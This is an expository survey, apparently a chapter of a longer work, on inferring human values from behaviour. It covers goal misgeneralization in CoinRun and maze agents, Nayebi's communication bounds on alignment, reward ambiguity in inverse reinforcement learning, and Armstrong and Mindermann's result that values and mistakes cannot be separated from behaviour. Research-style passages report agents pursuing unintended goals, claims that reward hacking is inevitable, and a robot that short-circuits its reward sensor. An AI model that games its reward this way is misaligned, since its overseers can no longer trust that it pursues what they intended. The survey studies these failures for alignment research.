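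Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure how severe this problem is for a class by its *star number*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class has a base hypothesis and, for each input, a variant that differs from the base on that input and none of the others. Rules of the form "turn left at least t kilometres from home" have star number 2. Rules of the form "turn left between a and b kilometres from home" have an infinite star number, because the stretch can be short enough to contain any one junction and no other. When the answers contain no errors, a class with an infinite star number needs on the order of 1/ε questions to reach error ε in the worst case, about as many as with random examples. If the star number is finite, the number of questions grows only as log(1/ε).

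Assuming that the stretch covers at least a tenth of the route brings the star number down to between 20 and 22. A modest assumption about the driver thus makes well-chosen questions far more useful. (People's answers do contain errors, and Hanneke and Yang proved that under one standard model of noise, choosing the questions eventually helps for every class with finite VC dimension.)

### Training examples that fit two goals

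When the examples fit several hypotheses and nobody asks further questions, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it adopts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this with goals. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

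"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training. Langosco and colleagues compared this to inverse reinforcement learning, where someone watching a skilled player on the training levels couldn't tell which of the two goals the player had. They also tried a version in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 trials where it reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, so it hadn't just learned to look for the wall.

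These experiments are now five years old, and much of the later work has tried to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Seeing the new situations without the answers also helped, as it did with the photographs of the new roads. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on the new levels without any reward information.

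The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training on two of three maze games produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. They also proved that including a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels distinguish the goals. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept this agent's policy whenever α ≤ ε.

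Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent has the most regret. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the levels that expose it, so the adversary keeps choosing them. In theory this rules out the failure. In the experiments it usually helped, but it still failed when such levels were very rare, and in one game a version with poor estimates of regret did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward on the levels that distinguish the goals, which a system trying to learn someone's values does not have.

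It is hard to predict which goal a network will favour. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, some on two objects in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were surprisingly coherent. Scoring each object and applying the noisy-rationality rule predicted the preferred object in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences in new situations even though its current task never required them.

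Language models can fail in a similar way. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this with models built for the purpose in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Training on one set of questions cut accuracy to zero on identical questions with a different label.

### How much communication alignment needs

If examples can't cover everything, people and AI systems could instead communicate until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication that would take. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has a finite number of possible states, D, and a function that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the states and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of the expected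 score on every task are within ε of each other. Nayebi proves that for some tasks and initial beliefs, any method needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but this depends on how many separate values there are. For one person and one AI system with 1,000 values and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or only a few kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if there are exponentially many values, or if billions of people must all agree with one another.

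A stronger bound multiplies the cost by the number of states:

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. A state described by only 100 yes-or-no facts already allows D = 2¹⁰⁰. But this bound covers only a particular class of methods, in which each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor and the agents first construct a shared set of initial beliefs. It also requires what they know at the start to fit together in a special way. Assumptions that the agents already share can make a great difference. In an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents with the same initial beliefs need a number of messages that doesn't depend on D at all.

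Nayebi also argues that finite samples systematically underrepresent rare states with high losses, which makes *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in the reward, "globally inevitable". The claim about rare states holds for ordinary random sampling. If a dangerous state occurs once in a million samples, 100,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. However, the proof about sampling uses a deliberately extreme case in which the agents' beliefs differ by an amount that shrinks as e^(−D), which is about 10^(−434) with just 1,000 states. The result concerns the number of samples needed before the agents can start to communicate. For reward hacking to follow, the system would also have to find the states that the samples missed and gain from exploiting them. That is a reasonable worry about a powerful optimiser, because its own actions can make a rare state common, which is the same problem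 as a large K.

Some of the assumptions make the lower bounds more convincing. Nayebi's agents are perfectly rational and know how each other's information is structured, so real people would probably find agreement harder. The assumption of worst-case tasks and beliefs is less convincing, because real tasks overlap a great deal. Someone who knows that a person dislikes pain can predict their answers to thousands of questions without asking each one. Nayebi accepts that such structure could make agreement easier. Nayebi also recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most harmful, though choosing those situations already requires some knowledge of what people value.

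## What demonstrations leave open when the demonstrator's decision rule is known

Suppose a learner has the correct behavioural model and the demonstrator's exact policy, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. It still cannot work out the reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. The set of these reward functions is the *ambiguity* of the behaviour under that model, and more recordings from the same environment don't shrink it.

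### The zero reward

As the example of the driver who cares about nothing showed, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. To avoid this answer, Ng and Russell added two conditions of their own. In the simplest case, where the reward R(s) depends only on the state, their method looks for the reward function that maximises

Σ_s [ Q(s, a_s) − max Q(s, b) ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

Here a_s is the action the demonstrator takes in state s, and the maximum is over all other actions b. The first sum is a *margin*, the amount the demonstrator would lose by deviating for one step. The method also caps the size of the rewards, since otherwise doubling R would double every margin. The second sum is a simplicity penalty with strength λ, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

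A reward function that is zero everywhere scores zero, which is lower than any reward function whose margins outweigh the penalty. But neither the preference for large margins nor the penalty comes from the demonstrations. Suppose a driver mildly enjoys every quiet street on the way to work. The penalty pushes the learner towards a reward function that strongly rewards reaching the office and ignores the streets. If the office moved, a car that planned with this reward function might take the main road instead of the quiet streets the driver enjoys.

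### Shaping and redistribution

Later work describes all the rewards that fit the demonstrations before choosing among them. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state and action, written R(s, a, s′), so that it can represent a driver's dislike of getting stuck in traffic and not just of choosing a road. Their results center on two kinds of change to such a reward.

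The first is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Entering a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts its full potential, discounted by γ. No later choice can affect −Φ(s₀), so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the demonstrator has no reason to act differently.

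For example, suppose someone can spend each day at home or at the office, and their discount factor is 0.9. Their true reward is 1 for each day that begins at home and 0 for each day that begins at the office. Shaping with a potential of 0 for home and 10 for the office adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward for going to the office and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 to the reward for returning. After discounting, a round trip adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Moving to the office for good also adds zero, because each later day there adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and those losses total 9 after discounting. The person therefore does best to stay at home under either reward.

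If a system then plans with the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.5, the terms no longer cancel. They add 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 to the value of the round trip and 8 to the value of moving to the office for good. Staying at home is worth 2 under either reward, but moving for good is worth 1 under the true reward and 9 under the shaped reward, so the system goes to the office and stays there.

The second change is *redistribution over next states*. It alters the reward for particular outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same:

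Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′), summing over s′.

Suppose a ring road is clear half the time and jammed half the time, and a side street is always worth 1. One driver gets 10 from a clear ring road and −6 from a jammed one, and for another driver these values are swapped. The ring road is worth 2 on average to both, so they make the same choices. If an outcome never occurs, redistribution can also change its reward by any amount.

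### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three behavioural models. Two of them are perfect optimality and noisy rationality. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, describes a person who maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ].

H is the entropy of the person's choice, which is largest when they pick every action equally often, and α sets its weight. The resulting choice probabilities resemble those of noisy rationality, but an action's value under noisy rationality is based on the person acting perfectly from then on, whereas its value under maximum causal entropy takes later mistakes into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who might miss a connection has good reason to take the direct train.

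Economists interpret the same formula differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the formula also describes people who always choose the best option but whose reasons vary from day to day in ways an observer can't see, as long as the unseen part of the reward follows a particular distribution.

For both noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and redistribution make up the entire ambiguity. Under noisy rationality, taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives

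ln P(a | s) − ln P(b | s) = β (Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b)).

The policy therefore determines the difference in value between any two actions in the same state, but leaves one number per state undetermined, which acts as the state's potential. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy contains 300 independent probabilities, while a reward for each state and action contains 400 numbers, and the difference of 100 corresponds to the potentials. If the reward also depends on the next state, it contains 40,000 numbers. The policy then leaves 39,700 degrees of freedom, 100 from the potentials and 39,600 from redistribution.

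A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals much less about their preferences than a noisily rational one. Suppose someone chooses cake on 70% of evenings, salad on 20% and soup on 10%. Under noisy rationality at temperature 1, cake is worth ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25 more than salad, and salad is worth ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 more than soup, so the learner knows to offer salad if the cake runs out. A perfectly optimal person with the same tastes would eat cake every evening, and the learner would never find out which of the other two they preferred.

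In general, an optimal policy shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. It lets a learner match the demonstrator, but outside a few special cases it doesn't determine how the remaining policies rank. The learner can identify all the optimal policies only if the demonstrator uses every optimal action. If two roads are equally good and a driver always takes the same one, the learner can't tell whether the other is just as good or much worse.

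### When the ambiguity does no harm

After watching a noisy demonstrator, a learner can pick any of the remaining reward functions, and it will rank all policies in that environment correctly. It can even pick one that contains no information beyond the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, the reward r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) always fits. It is a shaped version of the true reward R, with the person's own value function V as the potential:

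ln π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

A learner that only copied the policy could therefore compute this reward by taking the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities. If the environment and discount factor stay the same, any two policies differ in value by exactly as much under this reward as under the true reward.

The ambiguity also doesn't affect predictions of how the demonstrator will respond if someone adds a known penalty to one of the actions. Suppose a city puts a toll on the ring road, and we know how much it reduces the driver's reward. If we subtract that amount from both the true reward and a shaped version, the two still differ by the same shaping, so they predict the same response. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work showing that the ambiguity doesn't affect some other predictions about changed conditions either, though it does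 affect many.

The survey also describes a Google Maps model of route preferences as probably the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported that the recommended routes improved by 16–24%. This is a favourable case for the method because the system recommends routes on much the same roads that it learned from.

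### When the environment or the discount factor changes

The logarithmic reward can fail outside the setting of the demonstrations. A student might study most evenings only because it leads to a degree. Under this reward, studying is itself worth more than other ways of spending the evening, and the degree adds nothing. If the university closed, the student would stop studying, but a system that planned with the inferred reward would still choose to study.

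Skalse and Abate prove four theorems about such changes, two of which concern transition probabilities. If a behavioural model leaves redistribution open, and the new environment differs from the old one in at least one transition probability, then some pair of reward functions produces the same behaviour in the old environment but has different optimal policies in the new one. The stronger version uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and is at most 1. For any behaviour the demonstrator shows in the old environment, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

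The other two theorems establish the same conclusions for a changed discount factor when the model leaves shaping open, except in environments where actions do not affect what happens next. All three standard behavioural models leave both kinds of change open, so all four theorems apply to them.

The ring road shows how a tiny change can matter so much. Suppose that the road is now clear 51% of the time instead of 50%. A driver who gets 1,000 from a clear road and −996 from a jam used to average 2 and now averages about 22. A second driver, with the two rewards swapped, also used to average 2 but now averages about −18. The side street is still worth 1, so the first driver stays on the ring road and the second switches to the side street. Similarly, if the office has a potential of 1,000, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 makes leaving home for good look attractive.

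These theorems rule out a guarantee of transfer, but they don't show that transfer usually fails. The troublesome rewards in these examples are bizarre, and a learner that assigns them low prior probability could do much better. The student's case is more worrying because valuing study for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of a degree are both ordinary.

We could avoid the first two theorems by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, since no two reward functions of this kind differ by redistribution alone. Skalse and Abate caution that this helps only if the true reward has that form, which it doesn't for a driver who hates traffic jams. The assumption also leaves the potentials undetermined. A shaped reward written in terms of states and actions contains the discounted average potential of the next state, γE[Φ(s′)], which changes with the transition probabilities.

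### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom with a *normalisation*. They pick one action in each state, often the action of doing nothing, and assume they know its reward. With 100 states, this supplies the 100 missing numbers, so the policy determines the rest of the reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to assumptions about averages:

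Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) for every state s.

The analyst chooses the weights μ and the value g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the economists' version. In medicine, the weights could describe standard care, and g could come from records of how patients fared under it. The paper proves that, once μ and g are chosen, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour. The analyst can find it by training a classifier to predict the person's actions, taking the logarithms of its probabilities, and using ordinary regression to find the potential that makes the condition hold.

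The result depends entirely on the assumption, which can't be checked from the behaviour. For example, the person described earlier, who gets 1 for each day at home, might get −0.5 for travelling there from the office. An analyst assumes that staying put is worth 0 everywhere, which is true at the office but false at home. To fit this assumption, the method must give home a potential of 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Travelling home then appears to be worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. The analyst wrongly concludes that the person values travelling home but is indifferent to being there.

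This false reward predicts the person's behaviour perfectly until the road home closes and setting off no longer gets them there. The person would then stay at the office and save the 0.5, but the model predicts they will set off every day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that a wrong normalisation can fit the observed policy exactly and still make wrong predictions about new conditions.

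A learner with no such knowledge still has to act on some reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by whether they pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, prepare for the worst one, or average over all the rewards that fit. It proposes a way of averaging that doesn't favour some policies in advance.

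### Watching the same person in several environments

A better remedy is to collect evidence that distinguishes the reward functions. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in 2016, assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator and an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will. They proved that the experimenter can recover the reward as fully as behaviour allows with a small number of experiments, which grows only logarithmically.

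The logarithm comes from a procedure like this one. The experimenter assigns a reward of 1 to the person's favourite place and 0 to their least favourite. To measure a third place, the experimenter lets the person choose between staying there for good and a gamble that sends them to the favourite place with probability p and otherwise to the least favourite. If they stay, the third place is worth at least p. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten experiments locate the value to within about a thousandth. Optimal behaviour in the person's normal surroundings reveals little about their rewards, but these experiments reveal more because the person has to make comparisons that those surroundings never required. Amin and Singh also showed that, for an experimenter limited to a fixed list of environments, repeatedly choosing the most informative one is close to the best possible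 strategy.

A noisy demonstrator reveals more in each environment, so fewer can suffice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments determine the reward up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ enough. The argument comes down to counting equations. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, the true reward must satisfy both

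R(s, a) = ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ E₁[V₁(s′)]

and

R(s, a) = ln π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ E₂[V₂(s′)],

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. The learner knows both policies and both sets of transition probabilities, but not the value functions V₁ and V₂. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives one equation for each state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 400 equations in 200 unknowns.

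If the two environments are the same, the second set of demonstrations adds nothing, because the equations can't distinguish one potential from another. If they differ enough, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. That constant doesn't affect any decision, as long as no action can shorten the time over which rewards arrive.

Cao and colleagues also proved that observing behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors is enough. In the earlier example, someone with a discount factor of 0.5 would usually stay at home, but the shaped reward predicts that they would usually leave, so watching them would rule that reward out. Such evidence is hard to get for a real person, since people can't change their patience on request. One could compare a patient person with an impatient one, but only by assuming that they value the same things. Using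 two environments requires a similar assumption, that the person's values stayed the same when their surroundings changed.

### Choosing which environments to use

Villin and colleagues give a rule for picking the most informative environments from a fixed list, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment P, they calculate a matrix H_P that describes how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the weights. The response to a change along v is v·H_P v. This is zero for changes that amount to shaping and for changes that affect only unreachable states.

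Adding up these matrices over all the demonstrations so far gives a total, H. The learner then scores each environment by

g(P) = the largest value of (v·H_P v) / (v·H v) over all directions v.

A demonstration in a high-scoring environment would provide information about a combination of weights that previous demonstrations revealed little about. Errors in that combination would also do the most damage when the learner acts in P, so the learner asks for its next demonstration in the environment with the highest score. Because the matrices depend on the true weights, the method needs to warm up by cycling through the list first.

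The guarantee limits how much reward the learner could lose by acting on its estimate. After the warm-up, the largest loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. By contrast, the bound that Villin and colleagues obtain for continued cycling can grow with the length of the list, since most of the demonstrations may come from environments that reveal nothing new. The learner incurs an additional loss in an unlisted environment if that environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the listed ones reveal, and no number of demonstrations from the list can remove this loss.

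In one set of experiments, the learner trained in ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. After it had seen 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested it on 1,000 new environments. In some runs, the ten training environments differed from one another about equally. In others, some were nearly redundant while others were more distinct. The table gives the learner's largest loss of reward in any new environment, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

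| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Inferring the reward from a single environment worked worse than copying the behaviour. The harm from the arbitrary part of the inferred reward outweighed the benefit of the rest, even though the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers. In the evenly varied sets, nearly all the improvement came from using ten environments instead of one. Choosing the environments carefully added little there, but it mattered more when some of them were redundant. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse in both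 cases.

The researchers also tried sets of 100 small mazes in which the demonstrator was looking for one of three goals. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. It often selected mazes where walls blocked every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that they had no preference among the ordinary squares.

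Such experiments are easy to run in a driving simulator or a robotics laboratory, where an engineer can change the friction of a surface or the layout of a road. They are much harder to run on what people care about most, because nobody can move a person through a series of different careers or families to see what they do. The demonstrators in these tests were also programs that followed the maximum-causal-entropy rule exactly, at a temperature the learner knew.

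## Why values and mistakes cannot both be read off behaviour

If a learner knows exactly how someone turns values into choices, watching that person in several environments can narrow down their values a great deal. Nobody knows this for real people, so the learner has to infer both what a person values and how they go wrong in pursuing it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour can separate the two, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

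### Three accounts of the same dinners

Take again the person who picks cake over salad on 70% of evenings. Under noisy rationality at temperature 1, cake is worth 0.85 more to them than salad. Now suppose that the sight of cake creates a temptation, which adds 1.5 to its pull at the moment of choice but adds nothing to its real value for the person. The same 70% then gives

(r_cake + 1.5) − r_salad = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85,

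so r_cake − r_salad ≈ −0.65, and the person prefers salad. A third possibility is a perverse chooser, who follows the noisy-rationality rule with every reward negated and so tends to pick whatever they value least. For this person the difference is −0.85.

| Assumed behavioural model | Inferred r_cake − r_salad | Predicted share of cake | Better dish to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 0.85 | 70% | Cake |
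| Noisy rationality with a temptation of 1.5 | −0.65 | 70% | Salad |
| Perverse choice | −0.85 | 70% | Salad |

All three models give the same probability to every possible run of dinners, so a learner that initially considers the temptation model a tenth as likely as the noisy-rationality model will still do so after 10,000 evenings. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute the angel theory, but ignoring it does no harm because its predictions are the same as general relativity's. By contrast, a home assistant that picks the wrong row of the table will order the wrong dinner every night.

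Observing the person in a new situation can rule out a model without showing which choices are mistakes. Suppose the person orders in the morning, with no cake in sight. The temptation model predicts cake on 34% of days, while plain noisy rationality still predicts 70%. If the person orders cake on 34% of mornings, plain noisy rationality is wrong. But the person may really prefer cake by 0.85 and underrate it by 1.5 every morning. This account predicts the same orders as the temptation model, morning and evening, but differs on which ones are mistakes.

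Charging for cake doesn't identify the perverse chooser either, unless we assume that people dislike paying. If the charge makes cake worth 1 less, an ordinary chooser's share of cake falls to 46%, while a perverse chooser's rises to 86%. But a perverse chooser who enjoys paying would also fall to 46% if the charge made cake worth 1 more to them.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behavioural model a *planner*, and write p(R) for the policy that planner p produces from reward function R. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They let the learner know π completely, for every situation the person could ever be in, which means that no further observation could teach it anything. (Their policies are deterministic, but they note that a pseudo-random policy can stand in for chance.)

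Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. A policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that cannot produce π for any R.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, but it shows where the information has to come from. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

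P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

summing over planners. Without P(p), which says how plausible each planner is, the left-hand side is undefined. They see this as a case of Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be. An assumption that fills the gap, such as "people dislike paying", is a *normative assumption*: it says what counts as a value or a mistake, and observed behaviour can't confirm or refute it.

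### What acting on the wrong reward could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on the damage this could do from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell whether that reading or the one it gets for baking cakes is faulty, so either activity may have a low true reward.

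Scale the true rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent act for t steps. For every combination of a true reward R and a fault there is a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − R and the fault turns it back the other way. The agent sees the same readings in both cases, so it behaves the same. If it earns G in the first case, it earns t − G in the second. Write M and m for the most and the least that any policy could earn under R. The agent's regret is then

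- M − G if the true reward is R
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m if the true reward is 1 − R

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. If we pick the R for which M − m is largest, M − m is also the largest regret any policy could have. So every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of that maximum.

Suppose an assistant orders ten dinners, choosing each night between cake and another dish. The better dish is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. Ordering cake every night loses either nothing or 10. Alternating loses 5 either way, and no plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, and shows that half of the attainable value can be lost when a reward function and its inverse both remain possible.

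Armstrong and Mindermann's version replaces the faulty signal with a person's policy, treated as a corrupted copy of the best policy for that person's values. A NeurIPS referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought this step was easy and recommended emphasising simplicity instead. Everitt and colleagues had called even their own theorem unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the truth. The bound describes the worst case but doesn't show whether that case is likely. The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning has the same weakness, and there a preference for simple hypotheses lets the learner avoid the problem.

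### Simple explanations that are wrong

Let K(p, R) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pair. We might hope that the true values and the true mistakes are the simplest pair that fits. But three *degenerate* pairs are easy to build from any policy π:

- The **indifferent** pair combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. The person has habits and no values.
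- The **greedy** pair uses a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π(s, a) is 1 if a is what the person does in state s, and 0 otherwise. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and every slip was intended.
- The **anti-greedy** pair uses a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −R_π. The person hates everything they do and does it anyway.

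A fourth construction starts from the sensible pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that negates its input and then applies p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does, but it reverses every value the person has. The perverse chooser in the table is the simplest case, but the construction works equally well when p is a sophisticated model of human psychology.

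Running p on R produces π, so any compatible pair already contains the policy. A short piece of code can therefore turn any compatible pair into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy one, and another can flip the signs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. In most languages the greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison, so c should be small.

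Now let K_min be the length of the simplest compatible pair. Converting that pair into the indifferent one shows that

K_min ≤ K(indifferent pair) ≤ K_min + c,

and the same goes for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three are within c bits of the simplest explanation there is. For the sign flip, K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c, and because flipping twice restores the original, K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c as well. A pair and its negative never differ by more than c bits.

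Changing the measure of simplicity does little to help. One alternative adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair has to run the policy once for each available action, but with four actions that adds only about two bits. If the measure adds the running time itself, the greedy pair can still avoid the added penalty, provided the planner may read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, but answer that one could then use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

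Engineers, however, use *regularisation*, which penalises things like large weights in a network, rather than searching for the shortest program. Rohin Shah, introducing an essay by Armstrong on the result, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it is specific to program length and doesn't clearly carry over to arbitrary forms of regularisation.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

These proofs bound the complexity of the degenerate pairs but not of the sensible one. If the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, a learner that strictly preferred shorter programs would find it. The size of c also matters, since under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a lead of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The NeurIPS referee asked for an upper bound on the constant in the submitted draft because a large one would make the result much less impressive.

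Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim to conclude that simplicity misleads the learner. Their Conjecture 9 is that the "reasonable" pair, meaning the one in line with human judgements about rationality, is not close to minimum complexity. They can't define "reasonable" formally, because doing so would come close to solving the whole problem, so their case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

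The argument begins with how much detail a sensible pair must contain. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect called *anchoring*. Specifying a planner requires knowing not only that anchoring exists, but also how strong it is for this person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair thus determines how far the person falls short in every possible situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, the shortfall is zero everywhere.

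But the sensible pair's long description doesn't establish the conjecture, because the policy of a human brain dealing with a vast range of situations is also extremely long. The conjecture depends on whether the sensible pair needs information beyond the policy. Suppose people's brains represent what they want and then pursue it with errors. The shortest program for the policy might then work the same way, computing p(R). In that case the degenerate pairs would have to contain the sensible pair to produce the policy, and would be slightly longer than it.

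Against this, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of rationality vary a lot. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the same policy permits many splits into values and mistakes, choosing between them requires something besides the policy. The variation is decent evidence that people's judgements depend on more than behaviour, though it doesn't show that every split people would accept is far from the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple rule for getting from behaviour to values. That is some evidence against such a rule, but nobody in that time had a complete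 human policy to test one on. The referee first called the assumption unjustified, but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of it convincing.

The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture, because negating even the simplest pair adds at most c bits. Simplicity might sometimes favour the wrong sign. For example, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might store a list of pains and pick the action with the smallest total. If we read the stored numbers as rewards, we would wrongly conclude that the person wants pain but always chooses the action that brings the least.

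The choice of language matters here too. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion is false in a language where the string "0" means the sensible pair. Requiring the language to be c-reasonable doesn't exclude every such case. A language with a rich vocabulary for human psychology could still carry out the four conversions in a few lines, so the degenerate pairs would stay within c bits of the minimum, but the sensible pair might now be there too. Measuring simplicity relative to what the learner already knows, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose, would have the same effect if the learner knew a lot of psychology. In both cases, the assumptions about what people value come from the language or the background knowledge.

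### Assuming that people mostly get what they want

One commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed two more conditions, that the planner should do much better than random at getting the reward and that it should be quick to compute. The first condition removes the indifferent pair, since every policy does equally well when the reward is zero. It also removes the anti-greedy pair and, as long as the person is at all competent, the sign-flipped one. However, the greedy pair meets both conditions. A person who wants exactly what they do always gets the full reward, and the planner is quick to compute because it only has to run the policy a few times.

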